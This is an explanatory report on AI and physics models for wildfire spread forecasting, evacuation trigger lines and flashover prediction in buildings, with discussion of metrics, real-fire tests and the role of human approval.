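Dryad plans field pilots of Silvaguard in 2027 and expects to sell it in 2028 as a system that runs without a human operator. During the pilots, Dryad could send the pictures Silvaguard uses to an operator whose answers did not control the drones, and record each answer and when it came. The answers would show how often the operator would have stopped a drop, and comparing their times with the drones' arrival times would show how often waiting for approval would have delayed one.

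## Forecasting wildfire spread and deciding when to evacuate

If nobody puts a fire out early, responders need to know where it will go and when it will reach people. Clearing a town can take hours, so officials have to rely on a forecast and order an evacuation while the fire is still kilometres away. Physics-based models calculate how fast fire spreads for a given fuel, wind and slope, then move the fire's edge forward on a map. Learned models use patterns in satellite, weather and terrain maps of past fires to predict which map cells will burn next, usually over the following day.

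### Calculating the speed of a fire

Many simulators use an equation that Richard Rothermel of the US Forest Service published in 1972. It divides the heat that reaches unburned fuel by the heat needed to ignite it:

*R* = *I* × *x* × (1 + *W* + *S*) / (*d* × *e* × *Q*)

*R* is the speed of the fire's edge. In the top line, *I* is the heat that each square metre of fire gives off per minute, *x* is the share of that heat that reaches the fuel ahead in still air on flat ground, and *W* and *S* are corrections for wind and slope. In the bottom line, *d* is the mass of fuel per cubic metre, *e* is the share of that fuel that must heat up before the fire can spread, and *Q* is the heat needed to ignite each kilogram, which is higher for damp fuel. On flat ground, if *W* is 9, the fire spreads ten times as fast as in still air.

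The equation gives the fire's speed in one direction. To map the whole fire, simulators model its spread as an ellipse stretched downwind. FARSITE, a Forest Service simulator, draws a small ellipse at many points along the fire's edge, and the curve around all the ellipses becomes the next edge.

Castanet's *AI-powered vision gives meaning to wildfire chaos* describes work at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus, where Ladan Tazik used computer vision to trace the edges of fires in videos of experimental burns. The fires often spread faster than the rates in Canada's official prediction system, and they behaved differently from one another even under nearly identical conditions.

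Errors also build up during a forecast, because FARSITE starts each step from the edge it calculated in the previous step. *Fire-EnSF* (2025) tested a correction method on four California fires. The method runs a set of slightly different simulations and shifts them towards each new satellite outline of the fire. FARSITE alone drifted well away from the observed outlines, and the corrections reduced the error.

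Live data can correct a physics-based forecast in three ways. Infrared images from aircraft or drones can correct the position of the fire's edge, weather stations can replace forecast winds with measured ones, and the fire's recent progress can show that the calculated speed is too low. Smoke cameras are less useful for locating the edge because they mostly show the plume. In IBM's Japanese-language article *カリフォルニア州の火災によりAI検知ツールの競争が激化*, Derek Mallia of the University of Utah puts satellite pixels at between 300 metres and 2 km across, often too coarse to show a distinct edge.

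A learned model depends just as much on knowing where the fire is now, but the operator can't adjust the predicted speed of the fire by hand and can only rerun the model with a newer fire map or newer weather data. A model trained on daily maps may also make poor use of a drone image taken ten minutes ago, because its training data contains no examples of how fire spreads over ten minutes.

### Six models and two rankings

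*WildfireSpreadBench* (Gopakumar and Pannozzo, 2026) tested whether the best learned model depends on how researchers evaluate it. It used WildfireSpreadTS, a collection of daily satellite maps of 607 US fires, divided into cells 375 metres across. Six models trained on the 2018 and 2019 fires gave every cell a score between 0 and 1 for active fire on the following day, for each day of the 2021 fires. The same code calculated all the results.

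Only about 0.1% of the cells contain active fire, so a model that predicts no fire anywhere is 99.9% accurate. Researchers therefore use measures that combine precision and sensitivity, counted here in map cells. One of these is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 needs a threshold, because precision and sensitivity depend on which cells count as flagged. Gopakumar and Pannozzo used 0.5. Average precision avoids that choice by lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 in many small steps. With sensitivity *s* and precision *p* at each step *k*:

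average precision = sum of (*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₋₁) × *p*ₖ

Average precision depends only on how a model ranks the cells. If one model scores three cells 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, both have the same average precision. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first model flags all three cells and the second flags none.

The table shows the results with all 23 types of input data. The last row is a forecast that simply repeats today's fire map.

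| Model | Average precision | F1 | Sensitivity | Precision | Flagged area relative to observed fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCE U-Net | 0.529 | 0.329 | 86% | 20% | 4.2 times |
| ResNet18 U-Net | 0.401 | 0.585 | 57% | 60% | 0.96 times |
| ConvLSTM | 0.390 | 0.570 | 60% | 54% | 1.1 times |
| Logistic regression | 0.371 | 0.566 | 58% | 55% | 1.05 times |
| Flow Matching | 0.350 | 0.425 | 39% | 47% | 0.84 times |
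| UTAE | 0.322 | 0.080 | 96% | 4% | 23 times |
| Today's map repeated | 0.287 | 0.535 | – | – | – |

BCE U-Net is clearly the best model by average precision but fifth of six by F1, mainly because of a training setting. Fire is so rare that the researchers weighted errors on burning cells 50 times as heavily as errors on other cells, which pushes all the scores up. With a weight of *w*, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a fire probability of 1/(1 + *w*), or about 2% for BCE U-Net. UTAE had a weight of 964, so it flagged any cell with a probability above about 0.1%.

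This is more a calibration problem than a forecasting problem, and an agency could correct much of it. To flag only cells with at least a 25% chance of fire, the agency would set BCE U-Net's threshold at about 0.94. Gopakumar and Pannozzo did not test thresholds chosen on a separate year of fires, and they call such a test the most important follow-up.

A high F1 doesn't make a model the best choice for evacuation either. For every 10 square kilometres of active fire, ResNet18 U-Net flags about 9.6 square kilometres in total and misses 4.3 of the fire, while BCE U-Net flags about 42 and misses only 1.4. Whether missing more fire is worse than flagging more land depends on how many people live in the extra flagged area and how quickly they could leave, and F1 includes neither factor. For an agency with limited resources, Gopakumar and Pannozzo suggest instead comparing how much fire each model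 catches when all are allowed to flag the same total area.

The exact ranking is uncertain because the researchers ran each model once and could see the 2021 results while developing BCE U-Net and Flow Matching, which may have inflated those two models' scores. The year 2021 was also the easiest of the four in the dataset to predict by assuming tomorrow's fire map would match today's. Even so, ResNet18 U-Net, with 14.4 million parameters, only slightly improved on the F1 score of that simple forecast, and logistic regression, with 361 parameters, came close to ResNet18 U-Net.

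Adding weather and terrain data made little difference. Expanding the input from 7 to 23 types of data changed average precision by a mean of 0.03, compared with a gap of more than 0.2 between the best and worst models. One possible reason is a flaw in the dataset's software, which represents wind direction only by the sine of its angle. The sine is zero for both north and south winds, so the models could not tell them apart.

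### How close a prediction has to be

Researchers also have to decide whether a near miss counts as a correct prediction. In *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined this choice using their own model, WILDFIRE-FM, and ten general-purpose models of the weather or the Earth's surface. One task was to predict which 5 km cells in California would contain fire 12 hours later. The researchers scored the same predictions from each model under different rules for matching them to real fires.

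WILDFIRE-FM's F1 was 0.5% when a prediction had to match the exact cell and time, 29.7% when nearby cells or times also counted, and 59.1% under a third rule that accepted a match by either of the first two. An exact match would normally count as a near one too, so the third rule's definition alone doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled.

The ranking of the models also changed. AlphaEarth, a general-purpose model, ranked first under exact matching with only 2.1%. Under the loosest rule it scored 37.4%, far behind ClimaX, another general-purpose model, at 60.2%. On the separate task of predicting fire spread, looser matching raised WILDFIRE-FM's F1 from 37.7% to 81.0% but barely changed the ranking.

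The acceptable error depends on how people will use the forecast. A fire agency deciding which part of a county to send engines to can accept an error of one or two cells, which is 5 to 10 km on this grid. When officials are deciding whom to evacuate, the same error could lead them to evacuate the wrong town.

### New growth in Canadian fires

Models tested on WildfireSpreadTS predict where fire will be active tomorrow, which is largely where it is active today. The important question for an evacuation is which new land will burn. *DailyWildfireCAN* (Ettahri, Abdelwahed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Canadian dataset built around that question, covering 2,440 fires from 2017 to 2024 in 90-metre cells. Models have to predict only the cells that burn for the first time on the next day, so repeating today's map, which did well in the US test, finds none of them.

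The researchers tested models on a new year, new regions, and both together. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

| Forecast | New year | New regions | New year and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the fire by one cell in every direction | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.144 |
| Best model given one day of data | 0.287 | 0.233 | 0.192 |
| Best model given three days of data | 0.352 | 0.306 | 0.259 |

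U-TAE performed best overall, although it had the lowest F1 in the US test. The Canadian researchers trained it with a different method, which supports Gopakumar and Pannozzo's view that training choices matter a great deal, but the two datasets also differ. When tested on new regions and a new year, U-TAE found 29.5% of the newly burned cells. Of the cells it flagged, 29.6% burned.

These models are most accurate very close to the existing fire. Across the three test sets, U-TAE's F1 was 0.530 within 90 metres of the previous edge and 0.165 beyond 360 metres. A fire moving at 2 km/h covers 360 metres in about 11 minutes, so the forecast is weakest at the distances that matter most to a town. A simpler one-day model also did worse on fires above 20,000 hectares than on small ones, and it predicted a smaller share of new growth in fires that had burned for more than two weeks.

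Some of these errors come from the data. The weather inputs have a resolution of about 9 km, too coarse to show how wind moves through a single valley. If no recent satellite image is available, the model may get one up to 29 days old. The maps of past fires are also estimates, since clouds and smoke can hide a fire and satellites may pass hours after a cell burned. Removing the record of what had already burned from the inputs substantially reduced performance, so a current fire outline is one of the most useful inputs that aircraft and ground sensors could add.

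Even an accurate next-day map leaves out something an evacuation planner needs, because it gives no hour of arrival.

### Turning a forecast into a trigger line

An evacuation trigger is a place on the map where a fire's arrival prompts officials to order an evacuation. Incident commanders, the officials in charge of the response, usually choose a ridge, river or road that is easy to recognise. During Colorado's Waldo Canyon Fire in 2012, firefighters used a ridge above the Mountain Shadows community. Li et al. (2015) credit Thomas Cova, Philip Dennison and two colleagues with proposing, in 2005, a way to calculate such triggers from a model of fire spread.

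Their model, WUIVAC, joins many trigger points into a line around a town. It works in three steps:

1. A fire model calculates how fast fire would spread from each cell of a map to its eight neighbours.
2. The program converts these speeds into travel times and links the cells into a network, like a road map for fire.
3. It reverses the direction of every link and works outwards from the town, always along the fastest route, until the travel time equals the time needed for the evacuation.

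The line extends farther from the town on the upwind side, because a fire there would reach the town sooner than a fire at the same distance downwind.

If a fire spreads at a steady speed, the distance from town at which it should trigger an evacuation is its speed multiplied by the time needed to clear the town. If the fire is moving at 2 km/h and the town takes three hours to clear, the trigger line should be 6 km away. If the true speed is 4 km/h, the fire covers those 6 km in 1.5 hours and arrives halfway through the evacuation, with people still on the road. At that speed, the line should have been 12 km away to allow the full three hours.

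The three hours also have to include the time it takes to notice that the fire has crossed the line. A low-orbit satellite that passes four times a day leaves gaps of about six hours. In that time, a fire moving at 2 km/h could travel 12 km, cross the line and reach the town. Larsen, Dennison and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating dynamic wildfire evacuation trigger buffers using the 2003 Cedar Fire*, make the general point that an accurate line is of little use unless someone knows where the fire is. They suggest tracking it with infrared sensors on aircraft and drones.

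Dennison et al. (2007) drew lines for Julian, a mountain town in San Diego County. They assumed that an evacuation would take two hours and added a line at three hours to allow an extra hour. If a fire crossed a third line, at one hour, people might be safer sheltering in place than driving. The researchers also drew lines around the three main roads out of town, because a fire can close a road before it reaches any houses.

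The wind speeds used were the strongest hourly readings from each of 16 directions over eight fire seasons. This is a cautious choice, but future winds could be stronger, and each reading was a ten-minute average, which smooths out gusts.

### How well the lines have worked

Larsen and colleagues tested the method on a neighbourhood of about 160 homes near Poway, California, which had one road out. The Cedar Fire reached it at about 6 a.m. on 26 October 2003, having moved about 1.6 km in the previous three hours. The three-hour line was up to 1.4 km farther from the homes than the fire was at 3 a.m., so the fire would have crossed it earlier than necessary, giving residents more than three hours to leave.

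The result is encouraging but may be partly due to luck. For 3 a.m., the weather model predicted winds of 45 to 55 km/h, while the two nearest weather stations measured 27 and 14.5 km/h. Forecasting too strong a wind pushes the line outwards, so an error in the other direction would have pulled it in. For 6 a.m., the model predicted a northwest wind, while both stations measured wind from the east-northeast. The stations were 25 and 39 km away, so nobody knows which figures were right for the neighbourhood.

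The test was also only partly independent. Fire officials had mapped the fire's edge at 3 a.m. and 6 a.m., and the researchers used FARSITE to fill in the hours between, adjusting the wind until the simulated fire arrived on time. FARSITE and the trigger line use the same Rothermel equation, so they share some of its errors. The three-hour comparison is the strongest because it uses a mapped edge, but it covers only one neighbourhood in one fire.

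The estimate of how long people need can be just as uncertain as the fire forecast. In *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Triggers by Coupling Fire and Traffic Simulation Models*, Li, Cova and Dennison (2019) simulated the evacuation of Julian car by car. In one scenario, 95% of the evacuees reached safety in 160 minutes, but with twice the travel demand, it took 292 minutes. The two hours assumed in 2007 would have been too short in both cases, and the one-hour cushion would have been enough only for the lighter traffic.

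Because the simulated traffic varied from run to run, Li and colleagues attached a probability to each line. If nine out of ten simulated evacuations finish within a certain time, the line for that time has a 90% chance of being far enough out. This percentage accounts only for variation in traffic. The researchers used the same speeds to draw the lines and to simulate the fire, so the simulated fire always arrived at the predicted time.

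### Embers ahead of the fire

A trigger line is calculated as if fire advances across the ground from one cell to the next. But in a strong wind, burning leaves and twigs can land miles ahead and start new fires, as Mallia notes in the IBM article. Rothermel's equation does not include these spot fires, and the Julian study left them out too, along with fires that spread through treetops. Dennison et al. thought including them would probably have pushed the lines farther into the forests north and south of town.

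Embers can shorten the warning time as much as an error in the speed forecast. In the earlier example, suppose an ember starts a new fire 3 km ahead just as the main fire crosses the 6 km line. At 2 km/h, the new fire is 1.5 hours from town rather than 3, even though the speed forecast was correct. An ember could also cross the line well before the main fire does. Officials should treat any fire inside the line as a trigger for evacuation, so cameras or aircraft have to watch the whole area, not just the line and the fire's known edge.

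### Running many forecasts

A single forecast gives no indication of how wrong it might be. An ensemble is a set of forecasts with different winds, fuel moisture or starting points. A map cell's burn probability is the share of those forecasts in which it burns. *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations* (Lawenda, Krasicka and colleagues, 2026) used 10,584 simulated fires in a small part of Catalonia, one for each combination of three wind speeds, eight wind directions and 441 ignition points.

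Each combination counted equally, which is reasonable for deciding where to clear vegetation but doesn't show the danger on a particular afternoon. For a live fire, forecasters would have to start every run from the fire's current edge and give more weight to the winds they expect.

An ensemble can show how much safer a wider trigger line would be. Suppose that a fire approaches the town at 2 km/h in 60 of 100 equally likely runs, at 3 km/h in 30 and at 4 km/h in 10. The evacuation again takes three hours. For simplicity, the town is very small and the line is a circle around it.

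| Distance of the line | Runs in which fire arrives too soon | Area inside the line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 40 | 113 km² |
| 9 km | 10 | 254 km² |
| 12 km | 0 | 452 km² |

Doubling the distance removes the risk in these runs, but it quadruples the area in which a fire would trigger an evacuation. If fires are equally likely to start anywhere, the town would evacuate about four times as often for fires that start inside the line.

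Running a simulator thousands of times takes too long during an emergency, so researchers train faster machine-learning models to imitate it. BetaKit's *Mila, federal researchers develop AI tool to better predict wildfire behaviour* (2026) reports that one Canadian model runs 800 to 3,400 times faster than the simulator it is meant to replace, though it maps general hazard and does not track a live fire. EIN Presswire's *AI tracks wildfire spread across scales* (2026) describes a Hong Kong model that forecasts spread 2 to 72 hours ahead in seconds to tens of seconds, instead of tens of minutes. It reached an F1 score of 0.65 for early fires and 0.75 for large ones, but the researchers trained it on FARSITE simulations, so these scores measure agreement with a simulator, not with real fires.

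A model that imitates a fire simulation can also miss factors that the simulation includes. Lawenda and colleagues found that their convolutional models relied mainly on distance from the fire front and little on wind, although stronger wind clearly enlarged the areas likely to burn in the simulations. Such a model could do well on average and still fail when the wind changes direction, which is when a town most needs a new forecast.

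Most learned models of wildfire spread give a single prediction with no estimate of uncertainty, according to *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026). Some researchers have begun to add one. *Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning* (2025) found that a model's uncertainty was concentrated in a band 20 to 60 metres wide along the predicted edge. Using this band as a safety margin would be risky because it reflects the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, and the Canadian results suggest that large errors occur much farther out.

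*Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (2026) limits missed fire instead, much as the conformal method described earlier does for smoke detectors. It divides the map into areas to evacuate, areas to monitor and areas that appear safe, and refers the uncertain ones to a person. The paper claims a guarantee of catching at least 95% of the fire, or 100% if the monitored areas count as caught. The guarantee could fail if a fire spreads unusually fast compared with those in the calibration data. The 100% figure is useful only if the monitored area is small enough for people to check.

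### The cost of evacuating too many people

An agency that fears missing a fire can evacuate a larger area. Besides the usual drawbacks of a needless evacuation, this puts more cars on the road, which can endanger the people closest to the fire. In the Julian simulation, doubling the travel demand added 132 minutes to the evacuation, enough time for a fire moving at 2 km/h to advance 4.4 km. A neighbouring community that was not in danger could cause a similar delay by leaving on the same roads.

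Evacuation congestion is most serious in places with few exits. The Spokesman-Review's *Faster, fiercer wildfires are testing evacuation plans* cites a University of California, Santa Barbara study that found 2.5 million Americans live in small towns with a high wildfire risk and limited escape routes. Officials there can reduce congestion by evacuating in stages, starting with the people the fire would reach first. To do this, they need a forecast that accurately predicts the order in which the fire will reach each neighbourhood. If the fire is already too close, officials may tell people to shelter in place so that it does not trap them on the road (Li et al., 2017).

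The cost-loss rule applies to each neighbourhood separately, because the chance of fire and the cost of leaving both vary. A hospital may need to start moving patients at a lower probability of fire than would justify evacuating the houses next door, because it needs more time. But an unnecessary evacuation also has a higher cost for the hospital.

### Who issues the order

There appears to be no public example of an authority that issues evacuation orders automatically from a forecast. The closest system is Ladris Prime, which the American software company Ladris (2026) announced in July. Prime uses live fire data to continuously calculate which areas to evacuate and in what order. The company calls it autonomous, but an incident commander reviews and issues every order, and the software has no direct contact with crews in the field. In the terms used earlier, it is advice only. A few government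 partners are using it ahead of a wider release planned for the 2027 fire season. Ladris has published no figures on how often its recommendations are right.

The delay from human approval matters relatively little when the fire is far away, because planners can allow for it when they draw the line. If a commander needs ten minutes to decide, the line has to be about 330 metres farther out for a fire moving at 2 km/h, or about 670 metres for one moving at 4 km/h. Both distances are small compared with the 6 km error from misjudging the fire's speed in the earlier example. During those ten minutes, the commander may also learn that a road is closed or that the wind has changed.

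Planners can't make the same allowance for a fire that starts inside the line. If it starts 1 km from the nearest houses and moves at 4 km/h, it arrives in 15 minutes, and a 10-minute review uses up most of that time. Officials can agree in advance which neighbourhoods should leave if a fire starts in a given area, so the person on duty only has to confirm the fire and its location.

A commander's approval also provides little protection if the commander has no time to question the recommendation. Ladris says that commanders work under extreme time pressure and that conditions can change in seconds, and *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* lists over-reliance on automated advice as a possible harm. To judge a recommendation quickly, a commander would need to see when someone last confirmed the fire's position, which wind the forecast assumes, and how soon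 the fire would arrive if it moved twice as fast as predicted.

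## Predicting flashover in a burning building

Wildfires can be forecast hours or days ahead, but a burning room can become deadly within five minutes. The most dangerous change is flashover, when everything combustible in the room ignites almost at once. Researchers at NIST and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University have trained models to warn firefighters of flashover up to a minute ahead, using temperatures from a building's heat detectors.

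### How a room reaches flashover

Hot smoke collects under the ceiling and radiates heat downwards. Furniture and carpet warm up until they give off flammable gases, and flashover occurs when these gases ignite across the whole room. Mozaffari, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Study of flashover in full-scale room fires using imaging technologies*, give two common criteria for its onset: the smoke layer reaches about 600 °C, and each square metre of floor receives about 20 kilowatts of heat. Five of their seven full-scale room fires at Canada's National Research Council reached flashover, between 182 and 297 seconds after ignition.

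The timing of flashover is hard to predict because it depends on the air supply. A fire in a closed bedroom may use up its oxygen and cool, then flare up when someone, including a firefighter, opens the door and lets in air. A falling temperature therefore doesn't prove that the danger has passed.

Crews look for signs of flashover such as rapidly rising heat and flames rolling across the ceiling. According to NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger*, these signs are easy to miss in thick smoke, especially when crews are carrying heavy equipment and searching for victims. Christopher Brown, a NIST researcher and volunteer firefighter, calls observation the fire service's biggest tool but warns that it "can be very deceiving".

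### Working around failed detectors

A heat detector in the burning room could track the rise towards 600 °C if it survived, but most are designed to work only up to about 150 °C. Once the detector fails, a model has only the temperatures it recorded before then and any readings still coming from detectors in other rooms.

NIST researchers published two versions of a model called P-Flash in 2021. The version in *P-Flash* (Wang, Tam and colleagues, 2021) used 1,000 simulated fires. It estimated the missing temperatures in the fire room, then used those estimates to predict flashover. It was about 83% accurate in determining whether flashover had occurred and 81% accurate in predicting whether it was about to.

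The better-known version, by Fu, Tam and colleagues, in *Predicting Flashover Occurrence Using Surrogate Temperature Data*, skips the estimate and predicts flashover directly from the available readings:

1. A fire simulator called CFAST burned a virtual three-bedroom, one-storey house 5,041 times. The researchers varied the burning item, the room, and which doors and windows were open.
2. One detector in each of six rooms reported every 15 seconds. The researchers deleted its readings from the moment it reached 250 °C.
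3. A recurrent neural network, which processes readings in sequence, condensed each detector's recent history into a list of numbers.
4. An attention mechanism compared these lists to decide how much weight to give each room.
5. The model answered yes or no to whether flashover would occur within a set time, either 30 or 60 seconds.

For the fourth step, let *h*ᵢ be the list for room *i*. The weight that room *j* receives is:

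weight = exp(*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / sum over all rooms *k* of exp(*h*ᵢ · *h*ₖ)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. If three rooms score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. For a kitchen fire, the trained model gave the most weight to the nearby dining and living rooms. For a fire in one of the bedrooms, it gave very little weight to the distant dining room and kitchen.

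The researchers trained the model on 4,033 simulated fires, tuned it on 504 and tested it on the remaining 504. They tested it at several moments in each fire, half of them in the last minute before flashover. With the 60-second setting, it was right about 86% of the time. A "yes" counted as correct even if only 15 seconds remained, so this result does not show that the model predicted flashover one minute beforehand in 86% of the simulated fires, as NIST describes it. The model recognised 89% of the moments in that last minute and, by calculation from its precision, gave a false warning at about 16% of the others. The 250 °C cut-off also made the task easier than it would be with detectors that fail at 150 °C.

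### What happened with real fires

Fu and colleagues tested the 30-second version of P-Flash on temperatures that Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, had recorded during 13 fires in a real house with the same floor plan. The model did well on kitchen fires and fairly well on living-room fires, but it missed almost every bedroom flashover. In *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures* (2023), Tam, Fu and colleagues tested an improved model, P-Flashv2, on the same fires.

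| Correct answers on real fires, 30-second setting | P-Flash | P-Flashv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds before flashover | 54% | 100% |
| 15 seconds before flashover | 64% | 100% |
| 30 seconds before flashover, bedroom fires only | 0% | 100% |
| 15 seconds before flashover, bedroom fires only | 25% | 100% |
| When flashover was not imminent | 89% | 70% |

The first model's failures in bedroom fires came from how the simulator represented burning furniture. The simulator's figures for how fast a mattress releases heat came from tests in open laboratories. In a small room, the hot surroundings heat the mattress further and make it burn faster, which researchers call the enclosure effect. Temperatures in the real bedroom fires rose nearly twice as fast as in the training data. The kitchen fires burned wooden cabinets, which are less sensitive to this effect.

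The researchers checked CFAST against two real fires before training, and its typical errors were only about 30 °C and 10 °C. But those fires used gas burners, whose heat output the operator controls. The check showed that CFAST could predict how heat spreads through a house, but it did not test how fast furniture burns.

P-Flashv2 used 110,000 simulated fires and a stricter cut-off of 150 °C. In the simulations, doors opened partway through a fire, windows broke in the heat, and some fires burned against a wall or in a corner, where CFAST doubles or quadruples their heat output. The simulations also included more intense, fast-growing fires. The researchers did not test which of these changes fixed the bedroom failures.

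The perfect score is less certain than it looks, because only 11 of the 13 fires reached flashover. The model predicted flashover in all 11, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 72% to 100%. All 11 fires also took place in the floor plan the model was trained on.

With the 60-second setting, P-Flashv2 also gave false warnings at 10 of the 16 moments tested in the two fires without flashover. Both were cabinet fires in a closed kitchen, and they cooled as they ran short of oxygen. The temperature had first risen much as it does before flashover, and by the time it fell, the test had cut off the readings above 150 °C.

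Tam and colleagues attribute these errors to the simulations, in which every fire started on the floor, whereas the cabinets were higher up. The training data may also have contributed. Only 25,853 of the 110,000 simulated fires reached flashover, and the researchers trained and tested the model on those alone. The training data therefore included no fires that heated up and then died down without flashing over.

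The simulations leave out other things that matter in a real fire:

- **Uneven temperatures.** CFAST divides the air in each room into a hot upper layer and a cooler lower one, each at a single temperature. It can't represent a jet of hot gas that reaches one detector first.
- **Varied fuel.** P-Flashv2 trained on chairs and two kinds of mattress, with one item burning at a time.
- **Firefighting.** The simulated conditions do not include water from a hose, although a crew inside the house may well be spraying some.
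- **Untidy failures.** Simulated detectors work perfectly until they reach the cut-off, while real ones can fail earlier or report wrong values.

The model also needs a heat detector in every room. NIST notes that these are common in commercial buildings, but P-Flash was trained on a family home. Xie, Zeng and colleagues write in *AIoT-powered building digital twin for smart firefighting and super real-time fire forecast* that most installed detectors send only an alert when the temperature passes a threshold, not continuous readings.

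### Other floor plans and newer systems

P-Flash accepts a fixed number of detectors in a fixed layout, so a different house requires a newly trained model. FlashNet, which NIST and its partners published in 2022, can handle houses with different numbers of rooms because it represents a building as a graph. Each room's detector is a point, the lines between points represent relationships between detectors, and the model learns how heat in one room relates to heat in the others.

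In *A Spatial Temporal Graph Neural Network Model for Predicting Flashover*, Tam, Fu and colleagues (2022) simulated more than 41,000 fires in 17 kinds of residential building. They report that their model, FlashNet, predicted flashover 30 seconds ahead with about 92.1% accuracy, using detectors that fail at 150 °C. According to NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters*, this was FlashNet's best result, and the model missed fewer flashovers than the five others it was compared with. However, all the fires were simulated, so it is unclear whether FlashNet would have the same trouble with real furniture as P-Flash. NIST planned to test the model by building and burning its own structures.

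A later model, gFlashNet, needs less data to cover a new floor plan. In *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2024) adjusted a trained model using a smaller set of fires in the new layout. A fire service could do this in advance for buildings whose plans it holds, but not on arrival at an unfamiliar house.

Researchers in Hong Kong have worked more with physical fires. In 2022, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 21 fires in a one-fifth-scale room to train a model that could predict flashover 20 seconds ahead. Training on real fires avoids the simulator's errors, but a small room doesn't reproduce every feature of a full-size one, and 21 fires cover few of the conditions a crew might face.

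In 2025, Xie and colleagues tested a larger system in a three-storey building where Hong Kong firefighters train. Twenty wireless sensors on the first-floor ceiling sent temperatures every six seconds while wood burned on the floor below. A model trained on 75 simulated fires turned the readings into a temperature map of the first floor and forecast how it would look 60 seconds later. On simulated data held back from training, the forecasts accounted for about 92% of the variation in temperature. The researchers appear to have split the data by one-minute sample rather than by fire, so the model had probably trained on other moments from the fires it was tested on.

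This system forecasts temperatures, not flashover itself. The researchers estimate that the real fire reached only about 500 kilowatts. Mozaffari and colleagues put the power needed for flashover at 1,000 to 2,000 kilowatts in a typical small room with one open doorway. The trial therefore tested the sensors, radio links and map in a real building, but in milder conditions than those in which crews would most need a warning.

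*Hybrid AI Agent Merges Fire Forecasting and LLMs for Building Emergency Response* (HEP Journals, 2026) describes a newer system from the same university that adds a language model to answer spoken or written questions from occupants, firefighters and commanders. A fire model fills in readings from failed sensors and maps temperatures. The language model then writes and runs code to identify the dangerous areas, and turns the results into advice.

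The researchers checked the fire model against full-scale fires in Guangzhou, but they judged the system's advice by how closely its wording matched standard emergency plans. Advice can score well this way and still send someone through the wrong door. The system also can't yet reliably handle several sensors failing at once, which is likely to happen near a large fire.

Cameras could show flames and smoke movement that temperature readings do not. Mozaffari and colleagues recorded their seven fires with ordinary and thermal cameras as well as heat and pressure sensors, partly to provide training data for flashover prediction. Tam and colleagues cite an image-based model that predicted flashover up to 51 seconds ahead. They note that such models need a camera near the floor of the burning room or outside it, and few homes have one in the right place.

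### False warnings and missed flashovers

A false warning may cause a crew to leave a building where someone is trapped, while a missed flashover can kill the crew. Wai Cheong Tam of NIST says the team accepts a few false warnings and prioritizes eliminating misses. A miss may be worse than having no warning system if firefighters take the lack of an alert to mean they are safe.

Many of the false warnings in simulation were just early. With the 60-second setting, P-Flashv2 wrongly reported an imminent flashover about 20% of the time when flashover was 75 seconds away, and about 11% of the time when it was two minutes away. A warning that comes 15 seconds early does little harm. But these figures come only from fires that did flash over, so they don't measure how often P-Flashv2 gives false warnings in fires that never do.

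Suppose a crew attends four fires, one of which ends in flashover, and a model makes a prediction every 15 seconds for five minutes at each. With the error rates of the first P-Flash model in simulation, it would give about 3.6 correct warnings in the last minute before flashover and about 12.4 false warnings at other times. Only 22% of its warnings would be correct, although P-Flash was 86% accurate on a test with equal numbers of moments from the last minute before flashover and from other times.

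Whether 22% is enough to justify leaving depends on who else is in the building. In an invented example, a flashover would kill an average of 1.6 people in a two-person crew, and leaving when warned would save them. If there is a 20% chance that someone is trapped, and leaving lowers that person's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, then leaving causes an average of 0.04 deaths. By the cost-loss rule, the crew should leave if the chance of flashover is above 0.04/1.6, or 2.5%.

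Now suppose the crew can hear a victim, and leaving would lower that person's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. The threshold rises to 0.5/1.6, or about 31%, and the same warning no longer justifies leaving. The model has no information about the victim, so people should decide whether to leave, even if the warning is automatic.

### Whether a minute leaves time to judge

Firefighters crawl to stay below the hottest gas, and Fu and colleagues estimate that they cover about 3 metres in 10 seconds. The simulated house is about 14 metres long, so a crew might be 12 metres from the door and need 40 seconds to get out. A 60-second warning would leave them 20 seconds to spare, but up to 15 of those could pass before the first P-Flash receives its next temperature reading. With a 30-second warning, the crew could crawl only about 9 metres, which would not get them out of the house but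 might get them to a safer room.

Earlier warnings would help, but Tam and colleagues expect much earlier predictions to be less accurate, because the detectors would still be near room temperature. P-Flashv2 takes less than a second to make a prediction, so faster computing would save very little time.

A commander outside has too little time to approve each warning before the crew hears it. NIST envisages hand-held devices that receive the predictions through the cloud, so warnings could reach the crew directly. The crew could start moving towards the exit at once while the commander checks which detectors have failed and how fast the others are warming. If the commander cancels the warning after 10 seconds, the crew loses about 20 seconds, including the crawl back.

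A yes-or-no answer comes with no explanation, so the commander would have little basis for overruling the model in those 10 seconds. NIST researchers have used the DeepLIFT method to identify which rooms and moments most influenced a flashover prediction. This could help engineers find faults in the model before a fire service adopts it. During a fire, a commander would need something much simpler, such as a display of the last reading from each room and the time it arrived.

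## Changing exit signs, a robot guide and whether people follow them

People escaping a fire usually find their way by green exit signs, which always point the same way, even if smoke has blocked the route. Researchers have built signs that change direction during a fire and tested a robot that guides people to an exit. This guidance doesn't help if people ignore it, and it endangers those who follow it if the direction is wrong.

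### Whether people notice a sign

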